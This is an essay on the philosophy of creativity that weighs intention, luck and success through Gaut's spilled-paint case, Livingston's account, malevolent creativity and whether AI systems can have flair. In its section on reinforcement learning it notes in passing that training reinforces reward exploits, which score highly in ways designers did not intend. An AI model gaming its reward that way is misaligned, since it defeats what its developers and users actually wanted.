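# Goal-directed and accidental novelty in creativity and in AI behaviour

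## What is meant by novelty, accident and goal

On most accounts, creativity is the capacity to produce things that are new and valuable. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a creative thing must also come from someone who was trying to achieve something. The disagreement has spread to artificial intelligence, because AI systems now produce useful new things, and sometimes unwanted ones, and it is far from clear that they are trying to do anything.

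In 2010, the philosopher Berys Gaut gave the example of someone who accidentally knocks over a set of paints while walking through a studio. The paints spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original picture. Gaut concluded that this person would not be creative, because the painting was "purely the product of luck" (quoted in Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, *Creativity Reconsidered*, 2026).

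The picture is new, and people would be glad to have it. If the person who caused it was not creative, something must be missing, perhaps the intention to make a picture, an idea beforehand of how it would look, or the skill to do it again. Gaut calls the missing ingredient "flair". Helliwell's *Can AI create with flair?* explains that Gaut defines flair by listing four kinds of case that lack it, starting with works made by accident.

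Gaut's verdict is only about the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) points out that "creative" can describe a person, a process or a product. Somebody could therefore call the canvas creative and still deny that the person who tripped was creative.

### New and valuable

Most psychologists start from what they call the standard definition of creativity, under which a thing is creative if it is both original and effective. The usual reference is a 2012 article by Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger. *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco, 2026) describes it as still the most-cited paper in its journal. Other writers use "new" for "original", and "useful", "valuable" or "appropriate" for "effective". The definition requires effectiveness because novelty alone is easy to produce. A random string of letters is very likely new, and Kant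 had already remarked that there can be original nonsense.

To be creative, a thing needs both originality and usefulness, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of the other. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, illustrates this with two inventions. A wheel invented in the twenty-first century works well but is not original, while an aeroplane made of cinderblocks is highly original but cannot fly. Adding the scores for originality and usefulness would rate both inventions as very creative, so Simonton multiplies them, and a zero on either gives zero overall. Kim and Runco also multiply the scores, but they object that the product alone rates middling work too low, since 0.5 on originality and 0.5 on usefulness gives only 0.25. They therefore take the square root of the product, C = √(O × U), which gives 0.5 in that case and still gives zero for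 the wheel and the aeroplane.

Neither formula has a term for how the output came about. If judges gave the spilled painting 0.9 for originality and 0.9 for value, it would score 0.9, the same as a painting with those ratings that took someone a year. An account that judges creativity by the output alone is called product-first. A process-first account also requires that the output come about in a certain way.

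Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist influential mainly in the study of computer creativity, adds surprise to the list. By her definition in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, creative people can produce ideas or objects that are surprising as well as new and valuable. She ties surprise to the process behind the idea, and distinguishes three such processes. The first combines familiar ideas, as when someone adds wings to a horse and gets Pegasus. The second explores what existing rules permit, as Dickens did when he described Scrooge with seven adjectives in a row, since English grammar sets no limit on the number of adjectives before a noun. The third, which is the most radical, changes the rules themselves, as Schoenberg did when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key. The paint spill would surprise whoever came back to the studio, but it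 is less clear whether it meets Boden's condition, since the pigments mixed without anyone combining ideas.

### New to whom

A thing is new only by comparison with something. Suppose Leibniz had the calculus before Newton, and Newton did not know it. Newton's calculus would not have been new to mathematics, but few people would deny that he was creative in finding it. Boden, in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea has psychological, or personal, novelty if it is new to the person who had it, even if others had it earlier, and historical novelty if nobody had it before. Anything historically new is also new to its maker, so personal novelty is the weaker condition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia treats it as the one required for creativity. An idea can also fall between the two, if it is new to a field or a country but people elsewhere have had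 it for years.

This complicates Simonton's example of the wheel, which scores zero for originality only if the standard is historical. A child who had never seen a wheel and worked one out from rolling logs would have done something remarkable, and her originality would be high by the personal standard. That standard seems right for her because, as the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner explains, she did not copy. On Kronfeldner's view, it matters that the maker came to the idea independently, even if a stranger had it in another century.

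The sociologist Robert K. Merton, who studied scientists' disputes over who discovered something first, made nearly the same distinction, using the terms "originality" and "priority". Two scientists who reach a result independently can both be original, but only one can have priority. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because priority in science also depends on publication and recognition. A result recorded in an unpublished notebook can be historically first without earning the scientist priority.

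### Unintended, unforeseen, lucky

People call an outcome accidental when nobody intended it, when nobody foresaw it, or when it came about by luck. These often go together, which is presumably why one word covers all three, but in ordinary life they sometimes occur separately.

A woman cuts across the same lawn every morning to catch her bus, and after a month her steps have worn a bare path in the grass. She could foresee the path, and it didn't form by luck, but she never intended to make it.

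A cook makes a sauce from whatever is in the fridge, tasting and adjusting as he goes. He intends to make a good sauce and has the skill to do it, and he succeeds, but he could not have foreseen at the start what this particular sauce would taste like.

A beginner at darts aims at the bullseye and hits it with her first throw. She intended this result and pictured it beforehand, but it was still luck, and she would probably miss with her next ten throws.

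The cook's case matters most for the theory of creativity, because some philosophers hold that all creative work resembles it. Kronfeldner and Gaut both require what they call spontaneity, because anyone who could foresee the full result and every step towards it would only be carrying out a plan. Gaut therefore holds that a creative act must be partly unforeseen, though he also denies that accidents are creative. These two views are consistent as long as "accident" in the paint case means more than "something that nobody foresaw".

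The literature has cases like the path across the lawn, in which a pattern is unintended but not a matter of luck. Scientific American's *The Philosophy of Creativity* reports an example from the philosopher Matthew Kieran, in which a stroke victim produces beautiful patterns as a by-product of his actions. He does not aim at the patterns, but he produces them too reliably for them to be luck. Kieran grants that such a person could be creative in a minimal sense but denies that he is creative in the richer sense that fits an artist. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a snowboarder whose tracks, unknown to her, form a pattern that is pleasing from high above. It groups her with Gaut's studio visitor because she did not intend the pattern. Yet her case is at least a little different from his, since a practised rider leaves regular curves on most days. The visitor's spilled paint is unintended,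 unforeseen and lucky, so agreeing that he was not creative does not settle which of the three is the reason.

### Four things "goal" can mean

"Goal" is, if anything, a looser word than "accident". In the strictest sense, a goal is something a person consciously has in mind and wants, like the finished poem for someone who sits down to write one for a friend's birthday. Pearson and colleagues call acting on such a goal intentional agency, and they call the claim that nothing is creative without it the "Intentional Agency Condition". Currie and Turner (2023) likewise report that philosophers usually require an intentional process for creativity, in addition to originality and value.

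A goal can also guide behaviour without being conscious at the time. A commuter drives home while thinking about an argument at work, and takes a detour round a closed road almost without noticing. A representation of home steers her turns even though she isn't thinking about it. Creative work seems to be partly like this. The psychologists Roy Baumeister, Brandon Schmeichel and Nathan DeWall, whose review Scientific American summarises, argue that creative impulses begin in the unconscious and that conscious thought then edits them into a finished product. They cite experiments in which creativity fell sharply when another task occupied people's conscious attention, such as counting backwards by six while improvising on jazz guitar. This is evidence that consciousness contributes a good deal to creativity, but not that the aim has to be conscious throughout.

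Some behaviour persists because it scores well. A cat learns to scratch at the bedroom door in the morning by trying different things over several weeks and keeping the one that brings breakfast. The scratching is for breakfast in the sense that breakfast explains why the cat kept doing it, whether or not the cat pictures breakfast as it scratches. Natural selection works similarly over generations, and some theorists, including Boden in her later writing, are willing to call evolutionary processes creative. Gaut is unwilling to call even a tree with a distinctive canopy creative, because a tree has no desires or beliefs and so, in his view, does not act.

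Finally, a thing can have a goal because somebody else built it for one. An alarm clock rings at seven to wake its owner, but the purpose belongs to the owner and the manufacturer, and the clock would also ring in an empty house. An old objection to machine creativity puts all machines in this class. The survey *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) opens with a version of this objection, that computers originate nothing and only do what people order them to do. It attributes this version to Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843.

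A system is goal-directed if its organisation makes it tend to reach some outcome and adjust to obstacles, whether or not it is conscious. The commuter is goal-directed, and so is the cat if it tries the window after finding the door open and the room empty. The alarm clock is useful but not goal-directed, because it does not adjust to obstacles.

A person can also have goals and still produce something that serves none of them. Ismayilzada and colleagues retell two of Gaut's cases. In one, movements of the earth's crust produce diamonds, which are valuable and sometimes original in form, without a goal in any of these senses. In the other, the person in the studio does have goals, such as getting to the other side of the room, but the painting has nothing to do with them.

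Many disputes about creativity depend on which sense of "goal" the parties have in mind. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden warned that people use "creativity" in different ways and can misunderstand each other as a result. The same can happen with "agent". Pearson and colleagues use it for any goal-directed system, while Ismayilzada and colleagues explain agency as a capacity for beliefs, desires or intentional states. An AI system might easily meet the first definition and fail the second, so two people could agree that creativity requires an agent but disagree about which machines meet that requirement.

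Under Kim and Runco's scoring rule, an AI system's creativity score can depend entirely on how intentionality is defined. They let evaluators add factors to the formula, including intentionality, each weighted by an exponent: C = O^α × U^β × S^γ × I^δ, where S is surprise, I is intentionality and the weights add up to 1. They set I to zero for anything that an AI system makes alone, on the ground that algorithms have no creative intent of their own. Any positive weight on intentionality then makes the whole score zero, so a picture made by an AI system alone could score 0.9 on the two-factor formula and zero on this one. But setting I to zero assumes a particular view of what intentionality is, and the formula provides no evidence for that view. Someone who took I to measure whether a process had selected the output for scoring well would often have to give it a much higher value.

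### How reinforcement learning works

Many AI systems, including several whose unexpected behaviour has contributed to this debate, also learn through selection by score. In reinforcement learning, the designers write a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does, for example by giving 1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one. The system chooses its actions by a policy, a rule that takes the current situation and gives a probability for each available action. At first the policy may be close to random. The system acts, the reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to better scores than expected become more probable and the others less probable. This cycle may repeat millions of times. The algorithm is designed to maximise the expected total reward, usually r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first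 step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (here a discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In trial-and-error learning, a behaviour can first appear by chance and then become common through training. Suppose a system can pull one of two levers, where the left gives a reward of 1 and the right a reward of 10, and the untrained policy pulls the right lever once in a hundred tries on average. If the policy has not yet changed, the system has about a 63 per cent chance of pulling the right lever at least once in its first hundred tries. That first pull is luck, but its reward makes another more likely, and with enough training the system will pull the right lever nearly every time. By then luck is a poor explanation of any single pull, although nobody need have intended or foreseen the behaviour. Because the training algorithm uses only the number that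 the reward function returns, it reinforces a reward exploit, which scores highly in a way the designers did not want, by the same steps as a strategy they would admire.

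## Creativity as an original and effective means to an end

In *Explicating ‘creativity’* (2018), the philosopher Paisley Livingston proposes that a creative action is an original and effective means to some end. On this teleological account, novelty counts as creative only when it serves an end that someone is pursuing. In Gaut's example, the visitor who tripped in the studio left a new and beautiful picture, but he was not trying to make one, so the spill was not a means to any end of his.

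He doubts that everyone who uses the word "creativity" has the same concept in mind, and he does not try to capture every use. He looks for "a good thing to mean" by the word in systematic enquiry. Such a definition can depart from ordinary speech in places, provided it gets the clear cases right and is useful for the rest.

### Three high jumpers

Livingston starts with novelty, because the ordinary notion is too broad. Every event is new in the sense that it has never happened before. Even "first of its kind" excludes too little, since with a little effort one can describe anything as the first of some kind. Erich Segal's *Love Story* (1970), his example of hackneyed fiction, was the first best-selling romance by a classics professor at Yale, which has no bearing on whether the book is creative. He uses the high jump to explain which kinds matter.

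In 1961 Valeriy Brumel set the first of his six world records by clearing 2.23 metres. He used the straddle, which other jumpers already knew. Richard Fosbury gave up the straddle in the early 1960s and worked out a jump in which he turned his back to the bar just before take-off. He won the Olympic gold medal with it in 1968, setting an Olympic record but not a world record. About two years after Fosbury worked out his jump, Debbie Brill, a Canadian six years younger, independently developed a similar one. Her "Brill bend" came well before television made the "Fosbury flop" famous.

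Livingston finds it obvious that Brumel's jump was exceptional but not creative, and that Fosbury and Brill were both creative. All three shared the end of jumping as high as possible within the rules. Brumel used a familiar method to jump higher than anyone before him, while Fosbury and Brill found a new method. Edward Jenner likewise pursued the old aim of preventing disease by the new means of vaccination. When Luis Buñuel and Salvador Dalí made *Un chien andalou* in 1929, other artists had already set out to shock the bourgeoisie, but nobody had done it with a montage in which a man appears to slice a woman's eye with a razor.

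The high-jump example is persuasive, but only if the means is described at the right level of detail. Brumel presumably had his own run-up, so he was a minor innovator if his means was "the straddle with exactly this run-up", but not if it was just "the straddle", which was other people's technique. This is the *Love Story* problem again, and the definitions below do not solve it, because they rely on a judgement about which differences between two jumps amount to a different technique. Followers of athletics would mostly agree on that, but in a field without such agreement, two people could accept Livingston's account and still disagree about who was creative.

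### The definitions

Livingston gives two definitions of novelty. In both, A is a person, M is a means, and α is a kind of action, such as clearing a high bar.

**N1.** An action of kind α that A performs by means M is new if and only if nobody has used M for an action of kind α before.

**N2.** When A performs an action of kind α by means M, the action is new if and only if A has never used M for an action of kind α before, and A's intentional use of M does not depend on knowing that someone else has done so.

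N1 is met when the means are new in history, and N2 when they are new to the person. Fosbury meets both definitions, Brill meets only N2, and Brumel meets neither. Livingston thinks people have good reasons to care who was first, but he does not require being first for creativity, since what made Fosbury's invention creative is equally true of Brill's.

To get from novelty to creativity he adds the word "successfully" to N2. He calls the result the minimal creative action condition.

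**MC.** When an agent A successfully performs an action of kind α by means M, the action is creative if and only if A has never used M for an action of kind α before, and A's intentional use of M does not depend on knowing that someone else has done so.

MC applies to actions, so a person or a painting can be creative only indirectly, through what somebody did. The novelty lies in pairing a means with a kind of action, so the means itself can be old. For example, someone who has dried her hair with the same hairdryer for years can satisfy MC when she thinks of using it to thaw a frozen padlock.

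Only A's first use of the means counts as creative. Fosbury had been jumping backwards for some years by 1968, so on a strict reading the creative action was some earlier jump, not his winning jump at the Olympics. That seems right, although a technique that develops gradually may have no identifiable first use.

The clause about other people's use excludes copying. A may know about that use, but A's own use of the means must not depend on the knowledge. If Brill had heard about the flop, forgotten it, and then "rediscovered" it because the memory still influenced her, Livingston would deny that she was original. If she had worked out her jump and read about Fosbury's the next day, before trying her own, her first attempt would still have been original.

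The word "intentional", which appears almost in passing in the clause about copying, is what excludes Gaut's studio visitor, who did not use the spill for anything.

### Why the means has to work

Because of the word "successfully", a means that fails completely is not creative under MC, however new it is. Livingston argues for this with a chess example. Suppose someone is the first to work out an elaborate opening that advances the rook and bishop pawns, but anyone who plays it will probably lose to a moderately skilled opponent. He would not call the opening creative, even though its inventor sincerely believed it would help, because she wanted an opening that helps to win and this one does not.

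People call some early flying machines creative failures, so these machines seem to be counterexamples to MC. Livingston answers by dividing the inventor's action into parts. A machine that took off and then crashed because it lacked steering failed as an aircraft, but its design produced enough lift to leave the ground, which many earlier machines had not managed. The attempt to produce lift satisfies MC even though the attempt to fly does not.

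On this account, even a small success at a silly aim can be creative. A chess novice who wants to lose and discovers, after some thought, that bringing the king out early helps is mildly creative.

In *Creativity Without Value*, the philosophers Hills and Bird (2018) argue that creativity doesn't require success. They define it as a disposition to have many new ideas by using the imagination, and to carry those ideas through. They give the example of a torturer who devises a variation on the rack that kills its victims before they have suffered much. They argue that it is a bad instrument of torture, but that this doesn't show he lacked creativity in thinking of it. They also cite real cases, such as Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from the laws of logic, which produced a system that turned out to contain a contradiction. Another is Girolamo Saccheri, who in 1733 published several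 failed attempts to prove Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians ignored these attempts, but historians now recognise them as creative.

Hills and Bird's other argument is psychological. The astronomer William Herschel discovered Uranus, and he also believed that the Moon was rather like the English countryside and that the Sun was inhabited. The same powerful imagination led him to all of these ideas, so they find it unrealistic to call him creative only when he was right. This weakens MC less than it may seem to, because they are describing a trait of a person and Livingston is describing single actions. One creative trait could have led Herschel to some creative achievements and some failures.

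Frege and Saccheri are harder cases for him. He could look for parts of their work that succeeded, as he does with the flying machine. But then it is no longer clear why the chess opening fails, since advancing a rook pawn helps bring the rook into play, and the inventor may have wanted that too. He needs a rule for which parts count, and the natural one is that a part counts if it is progress towards the larger end, as leaving the ground is progress towards flying. Saccheri's work fails by that rule, because the parallel postulate does not follow from Euclid's other axioms, so nothing Saccheri did could have been progress towards proving it. Anyone who is confident that Saccheri was creative therefore has a good reason to reject the success condition, or at least to apply it to something other than his stated aim.

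### Ends that are not good

Livingston does not require the end to be worth reaching. The psychologist Carl Rogers made the same point in 1954, when he compared someone who finds a way to relieve pain with someone who devises a subtler torture for political prisoners, and said that both seemed creative to him. Livingston's example is a sadist who builds a device that causes more pain than any before it. Building the device counts as a creative action under MC because it is new and it works, even though it does nobody any good.

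In 1999, the philosopher David Novitz proposed that creative acts must be intended to have real value for some people, and must have the potential to do so. Livingston asks whether the sadist's own satisfaction is a real value. If so, Novitz's condition excludes very little and doesn't support the idea that creativity is admirable. Otherwise, Novitz needs an argument for excluding the sadist's ingenious and effective invention.

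Novitz argued in 2003 that creation and destruction are opposites, so a destructive act cannot be creative. But an act can create one thing while it harms another, and a sadist need not destroy his victim. Matthew Kieran has also pointed out that destroying something can be good if the thing is bad enough.

A weaker proposal is that a person must value what they do for it to be creative. Livingston replies with the example of a different sadist, who does not value what he does but cannot control his cravings and keeps finding clever new ways to satisfy them. If this man is creative, then a creative act does not have to be valued even by the person who does it.

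The dispute is partly about words. As James Pearson notes in *The Value of Malevolent Creativity* (2020), Novitz called such acts "ingenious destructiveness", so he did not deny that they were ingenious. He and Livingston could agree on everything the sadist did and thought and still disagree about what to call him. But Livingston is looking for a useful meaning, and putting the sadist in the same class as a good engineer is useful for studying how people arrive at new methods, since much the same questions apply to both.

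Psychologists have studied harmful inventions in this way. Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley argue in *Malevolent Creativity* (2008) that people who want to do harm can also be creative. According to Pearson, their main example is the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their test is whether an act achieves its purpose, even if it does not benefit the common good. Cropley and Cropley, in *Creativity and Crime* (2013), similarly define creativity as generating novelty to reach goals that are useful to whoever generates it. This is very close to MC, except that Cropley and his co-authors apply the test of effectiveness only to what they call functional creativity, and have a separate category for aesthetic creativity. Livingston uses one test for both, so *Un chien andalou* has to pass it too, which it did by baffling and annoying its audience.

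Gaut objects that on the functional view the attacks would not have been creative if someone had foiled them, although the creativity was presumably in thinking of the plan. Pearson adds that Livingston's treatment of the flying machines does not help here, because a foiled plot may achieve nothing. Gaut's own solution is that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, and a plot can be good of its kind even if the police stop it. Hills and Bird reply that everything belongs to many kinds. If the relevant kind is the one its maker intended, the rack that kills too quickly is a bad example of its kind, but they still think its inventor was creative.

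A simpler way to reconcile MC with the foiled plot is to treat making the plan as an action with its own end, which is to produce a plan that would work. *Malevolent Creativity and Malevolent Innovation* makes a similar distinction between "malevolent creativity", which generates harmful new ideas, and "malevolent innovation", which puts them into practice. By this distinction, the plotters had already succeeded at the creative part when the police arrived. However, this weakens the idea of success, because a plan now only has to be one that would work, even if it never does.

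Pearson drops effectiveness entirely as a requirement for creativity. He holds that a creative thing is valuable because it causes a surprise close to wonder in whoever calls it creative, and that even horrifying things can do this. As evidence, he cites research in which curiosity was one of the main emotions that led Americans to follow the news of the 2001 attacks. This is weak evidence, because people can be curious about a disaster without being struck by its originality.

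A colleague told Pearson that she considered Bernard Madoff's investment fraud creative yet felt nothing positive about it. He answered that she could not say what was new in the fraud and was relying on the surprise of some better-informed person. If he can always give that answer, it is hard to see what could count against his theory. He does require, however, that people have good reason to believe that somebody produced a thing purposefully and without copying, because they would marvel at a cowpat that happened to look like the *Mona Lisa* but would not call it creative.

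### New ends

In all of these cases the end is already set, and the novelty is in how someone pursues it. Gaut objected to Livingston that people can also be creative about ends. Someone might have been the first to value friendship, beauty or freedom for its own sake, without finding any new way to get it.

Livingston partly concedes the point. If Gaut is right, he says, N1 should state only a sufficient condition for novelty, with "if" in place of "if and only if". But he doubts that the first person to value friendship would have achieved anything creative by doing so, because valuing something is not yet doing anything about it. The creative achievement would be finding new ways to bring it about. He does not seem entirely settled on this, because later in the chapter he describes creativity as originality in devising "means or final ends", and then mentions only means in his conclusion.

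The reply is convincing when someone merely finds herself with a new value. If she woke up one morning caring about lichens, nobody would call that an achievement. The reply is less convincing when someone works out a new end. Somebody must have been the first to suggest seeing who could jump over the highest bar. Jumping and bars already existed, but this person devised the goal that Brumel, Fosbury and Brill would all later pursue, and that seems at least as creative as devising a new way of taking off.

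Livingston could say that the contest was itself a new means to an older end, such as passing an afternoon or finding out who was the best athlete. This is quite plausible for the high jump. But nearly every new goal serves some wider goal, so if he gives this answer every time, his claim that creativity lies in the means becomes almost impossible to dispute. The answer also doesn't help with Gaut's example of someone who values friendship or beauty for its own sake.

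Accepting the objection also creates a problem, because an end is not effective or ineffective at anything, so the success condition cannot apply to new ends as it stands. New ends would need a different test, perhaps whether they are really worth pursuing, and this would bring back the requirement of a good end, which the sadist example was supposed to remove. This gives Livingston a motive for resisting Gaut, though it does not show that Gaut is wrong. The objection is compatible with the more modest claim that MC describes creativity in pursuing an end one already has.

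### A lucky draw and a second spill

Even within that narrower scope, it is unclear how MC treats luck. Gaut's visitor did not intend to make a picture, and the paint also fell as it did by luck. To find out whether MC excludes the lack of intention, the luck, or both, we need cases that have only one of them.

A gardener wants to keep slugs off her lettuces. She writes the names of twenty things from her shed on slips of paper, draws one without looking, and gets walnut shells. She has never heard of anyone using them against slugs. She spreads them round the lettuces, and the slugs stay away. None of the other nineteen things would have worked.

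She achieved her end by intentionally using the shells, which she had never used for this purpose before, and she copied nobody. Her action is therefore creative according to MC. Yet she had no more reason to choose the shells than anything else in the shed, and her chance of drawing them was 5 per cent. Suppose a neighbour with the same twenty things tries each in turn, watches what happens and keeps what works. He is bound to find the shells eventually. His action is also creative according to MC, although his success came from his method rather than from a lucky draw.

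Livingston says that his account allows for chance in the creative process and is compatible with Gaut's emphasis on skill. However, the account doesn't require skill. He also mentions two ways to make MC stricter: requiring the person to know more about earlier work, or raising the standard of success. Neither would exclude the gardener, who might have read every book on slugs and whose shells might work perfectly.

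The word "intentional" in MC could be read to exclude her, but that reading would also exclude many inventors who tried something without much hope and found that it worked. On that reading, she intentionally spread the shells but did not intentionally protect the lettuces, because nobody intentionally does what they achieve only by luck.

Suppose that the visitor in Gaut's studio likes his accidental picture. He puts up a fresh canvas, knocks the paints over again on purpose, and gets a second beautiful picture that looks nothing like the first. He has never heard of artists who drip or pour their paint. Under MC, the second spill is creative. The first does not count as an earlier use of the same means, because he was not using it to make a picture, and he learned the method from his own accident rather than from someone else. The second spill also meets Gaut's spontaneity requirement,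 since the visitor has no idea what his picture will look like.

He had no more control over the paint the second time than the first, but he now saw a spill as a way to paint. That is a real discovery, and it seems right to give him credit for it. However, MC also requires the picture to succeed. If the paint had run together into a brown puddle, his attempt would not have been creative, even though he would have had the same idea and given the table the same push. And if he spills the paints a third time, he gets no credit under MC however good the picture is, because he has used the method before.

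MC excludes copying and lack of intention, but not luck. Its success condition even makes some verdicts depend on luck, since a person can lose credit for an idea because of how the paint happens to run. Livingston discusses a rival condition from the philosopher James Grant that avoids this. Grant requires that the person could plausibly believe the idea had a reasonable chance of adding significant value, even if it ended up failing, and that the idea be neither derivative nor obvious. The gardener fails this test because she had no reason to expect anything of walnut shells in particular. Frege passes because his project was reasonable, even though it collapsed. The man with the paints is a borderline case, because one lucky picture gives him only a little reason to expect another. But the hopeless chess opening might also pass, if its inventor knew too little about chess to see what was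 wrong with it.

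## The argument that accidents are not creative

Under Livingston's definition, a person gets credit for a lucky success as long as she was trying. Other philosophers use accidents to argue that creativity requires intention. Their argument has two premises.

1. The visitor who knocked over the paints was not creative, even though the picture was new and beautiful.
2. The best explanation of this is that he did not intend to make a picture.

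They conclude that nobody is creative in producing something unintentionally. The strictest version of this conclusion is the Intentional Agency Condition, which Pearson and colleagues reject.

The first premise is hard to deny. The psychologist Teresa Amabile wrote in 2020 that judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from, and on her view the spilled picture might well be creative. But calling the visitor creative goes further, and even Pearson and colleagues, who want a looser definition, are unwilling to do that. The second premise is more doubtful.

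### Luck or lack of intention

Gaut gave luck as the reason for his verdict. Pearson and colleagues take him to mean that the visitor did not consciously intend the picture. Helliwell disagrees, pointing out that Gaut does not mention intention in the passage and that he asks only that a creative action show "at least a relevant purpose". A reader could therefore agree with Gaut's verdict and his reason for it without accepting the Intentional Agency Condition.

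The spill was both unintended and lucky, so we need other cases to tell which of the two disqualifies it. Luck can take away credit even for an intended result. Rimmer (2017), in *Creativity, Skill, and Achievement*, gives the example of an archer who aims at a target and hits it only because of a gust of wind. She gets no credit for the hit. Suppose, similarly, that a painter has planned a picture in full detail, but trips while carrying her paints to the canvas, and by coincidence they spill into exactly that picture. She deserves credit for the idea, but no more credit than the visitor for how the paint landed. Lack of intention explains this verdict only for the visitor, since the painter intended the picture, but luck explains it for both.

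Defenders of the intention condition could answer that creativity requires both intention and the absence of luck. To support this, they need an example of something that is unintended, did not come about by luck, and is clearly not creative. Suppose a painter cleans her brushes on the same cloth for twenty years. Because she always mixes her colours in a certain way, the cloth slowly becomes something a gallery would be glad to hang. She never intended this, but it wasn't luck either, since any cloth she used would have ended up with much the same harmony of colours. Some people would call the cloth creative and others would not, so it supports the intention condition much less than the spill seemed to.

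The philosophers Paul and Stokes defend a requirement of agency in *Attributing Creativity* (2018). In its simpler version, a thing is creative only if it is "the non-accidental result of agency". The cloth meets this condition because it resulted reliably from things the painter did on purpose, although making a pattern was not one of them. A theory can therefore require an agent without requiring that the agent intended the product.

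Paul and Stokes also describe an imaginary world that comes closer to supporting the stricter condition. Its inhabitants produce the counterparts of our artworks and tools by instinct, as easily as we breathe, and without intending to. These products are not flukes, because the inhabitants are naturally equipped to make whatever is useful. Paul and Stokes judge that this world would contain no creativity at all, though they are cautious about how well anyone can imagine it.

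This is plausible if the inhabitants are like bees, which build much the same comb in every generation. But then the world may lack creativity because it lacks novelty, or the spontaneity that Gaut and Kronfeldner require. Suppose instead that the inhabitants could face an entirely new problem, try something, and adjust it until it worked, without a conscious aim. It would then be much less obvious that they lacked creativity, and they would also begin to look goal-directed.

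### What Gaut means by flair

For Gaut, flair requires more than the absence of accident, since accidents are only one of the four kinds of case he says lack it. Helliwell lists the other three as follows.

- **Mechanical search.** Someone finds a good result by working through all the available combinations. Gaut's example is Charles Goodyear, who mixed raw rubber with one material after another before he discovered vulcanisation, the treatment that makes rubber durable.
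- **Following exact rules.** Someone paints by numbers, so that another person has already made all the decisions.
- **Not knowing when to stop.** Chimpanzees and young children who paint often keep adding paint until they spoil the picture. The trainer gets an attractive picture by taking it away at the right moment, so it is the trainer who evaluates it.

Creativity would then require a relevant purpose, some understanding or skill, judgement in applying any rules, and an ability to evaluate the work. Most of these requirements have little to do with intention. Goodyear and the person painting by numbers both know what they are trying to do, and do it on purpose. If Gaut is right about them, intention is not enough for creativity, whether or not it is necessary.

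Helliwell thinks Goodyear is a poor example of mechanical search. Goodyear tried materials more or less as they came to hand, and by Novitz's account he made the discovery when he accidentally dropped one of his mixtures on a hot surface. Helliwell adds that anyone who did search systematically would need some understanding, either of the options or of what would count as success.

The dropped mixture better illustrates the role that Gaut leaves for chance. He excludes only pure luck, and describes serendipity as "the skilful use of chance". Goodyear did not plan to heat that mixture, but he recognised what the heat had done to it. Rimmer likewise cites the discovery of penicillin as a creative success that involved luck. Mould got into a dish of bacteria by chance, and Alexander Fleming noticed that the bacteria near it had died and investigated why.

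Even the studio visitor could earn a little credit in this way, for keeping the picture though not for making it. He would earn it if he had picked up a rag to wipe the canvas, looked again, and left it alone because he recognised that the picture was good.

### Whether AI can have flair

Gaut argues that computers cannot be creative because they cannot understand anything. He relies on a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand either. Helliwell replies that this is far from settled. Boden, for example, has defended a version of the reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook and the room.

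Helliwell's main answer, which does not depend on whether Searle was right, is that an AI system can have skill. Gaut writes in one place that Goodyear's search showed "no understanding or skill", which suggests that skill alone might be enough. Gaut describes skill as an ability that not everyone has, that counts as an accomplishment, and that one can practise and learn. Helliwell argues that an AI system can fit this description, since only some programs can make good images, people admire the results, and the programs learn from examples and improve through repeated trials. Skill also does not seem to require understanding. A great athlete may be unable to explain what she does, and a coach may understand a sport very well without being able to play it.

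Gaut's example of an uncreative machine is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through vast numbers of positions. Helliwell chooses a different kind of system, the generative adversarial network, which makes images and has two parts. A generator produces pictures, which are random at first. A discriminator, which learns from a collection of existing pictures, scores each new picture on how plausibly it could belong to that collection. The training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the generator, so that its pictures gradually resemble those in the collection more closely.

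Helliwell argues that this system can meet the other requirements for flair. Its pictures depend partly on random input, but after training they are not pure luck. The system is not painting by numbers, because no designer writes rules that determine what each picture will look like. The discriminator also evaluates the pictures, which the chimpanzee does not do.

The point about evaluation is not very convincing. The discriminator scores pictures during training, but afterwards people usually run the generator alone, and it doesn't examine its finished pictures or decide which to keep. The score also measures resemblance to existing pictures, which is an odd standard for original work, although some variants also reward departures from familiar styles. A language model that drafts a story, criticises the draft and rewrites it would be a better example of evaluation directed at the task.

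A process can also avoid pure luck without having a purpose. Helliwell notes that one can read each of Gaut's conditions negatively, as excluding something, or positively, as requiring something. Her discussion of randomness shows only that the pictures do not result from pure luck. For the positive requirement, she argues separately that an AI system can act purposively without intentions. She accepts that such a system would not be a full agent but concludes that it could still have flair.

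Someone who shares Gaut's view could object that skill and evaluation matter only because an agent exercises them. To decide whether that is right, we need an independent reason to think creativity requires an agent.

### The argument from praise

Paul and Stokes argue that people who call someone creative are praising that person. Praise is appropriate only if the person is responsible for what they did, and responsibility requires intentional agency, so creativity requires intentional agency. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, they apply this view to AI art. They think people are reluctant to call even beautiful AI pictures creative because creativity expresses agency.

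Paul and Stokes support the link with examples from ordinary speech. "That sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense, although a sunset can be beautiful. "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it" sounds contradictory. In another example, Maggie calls a Jackson Pollock painting creative and Phil asks her why. She would probably describe how Pollock worked, with the canvas on the floor and paint dripping from sticks and trowels, and what he was trying to express. Paul and Stokes infer that calling a painting creative is partly a judgement about how somebody made it. They do not claim that any of these arguments is conclusive on its own.

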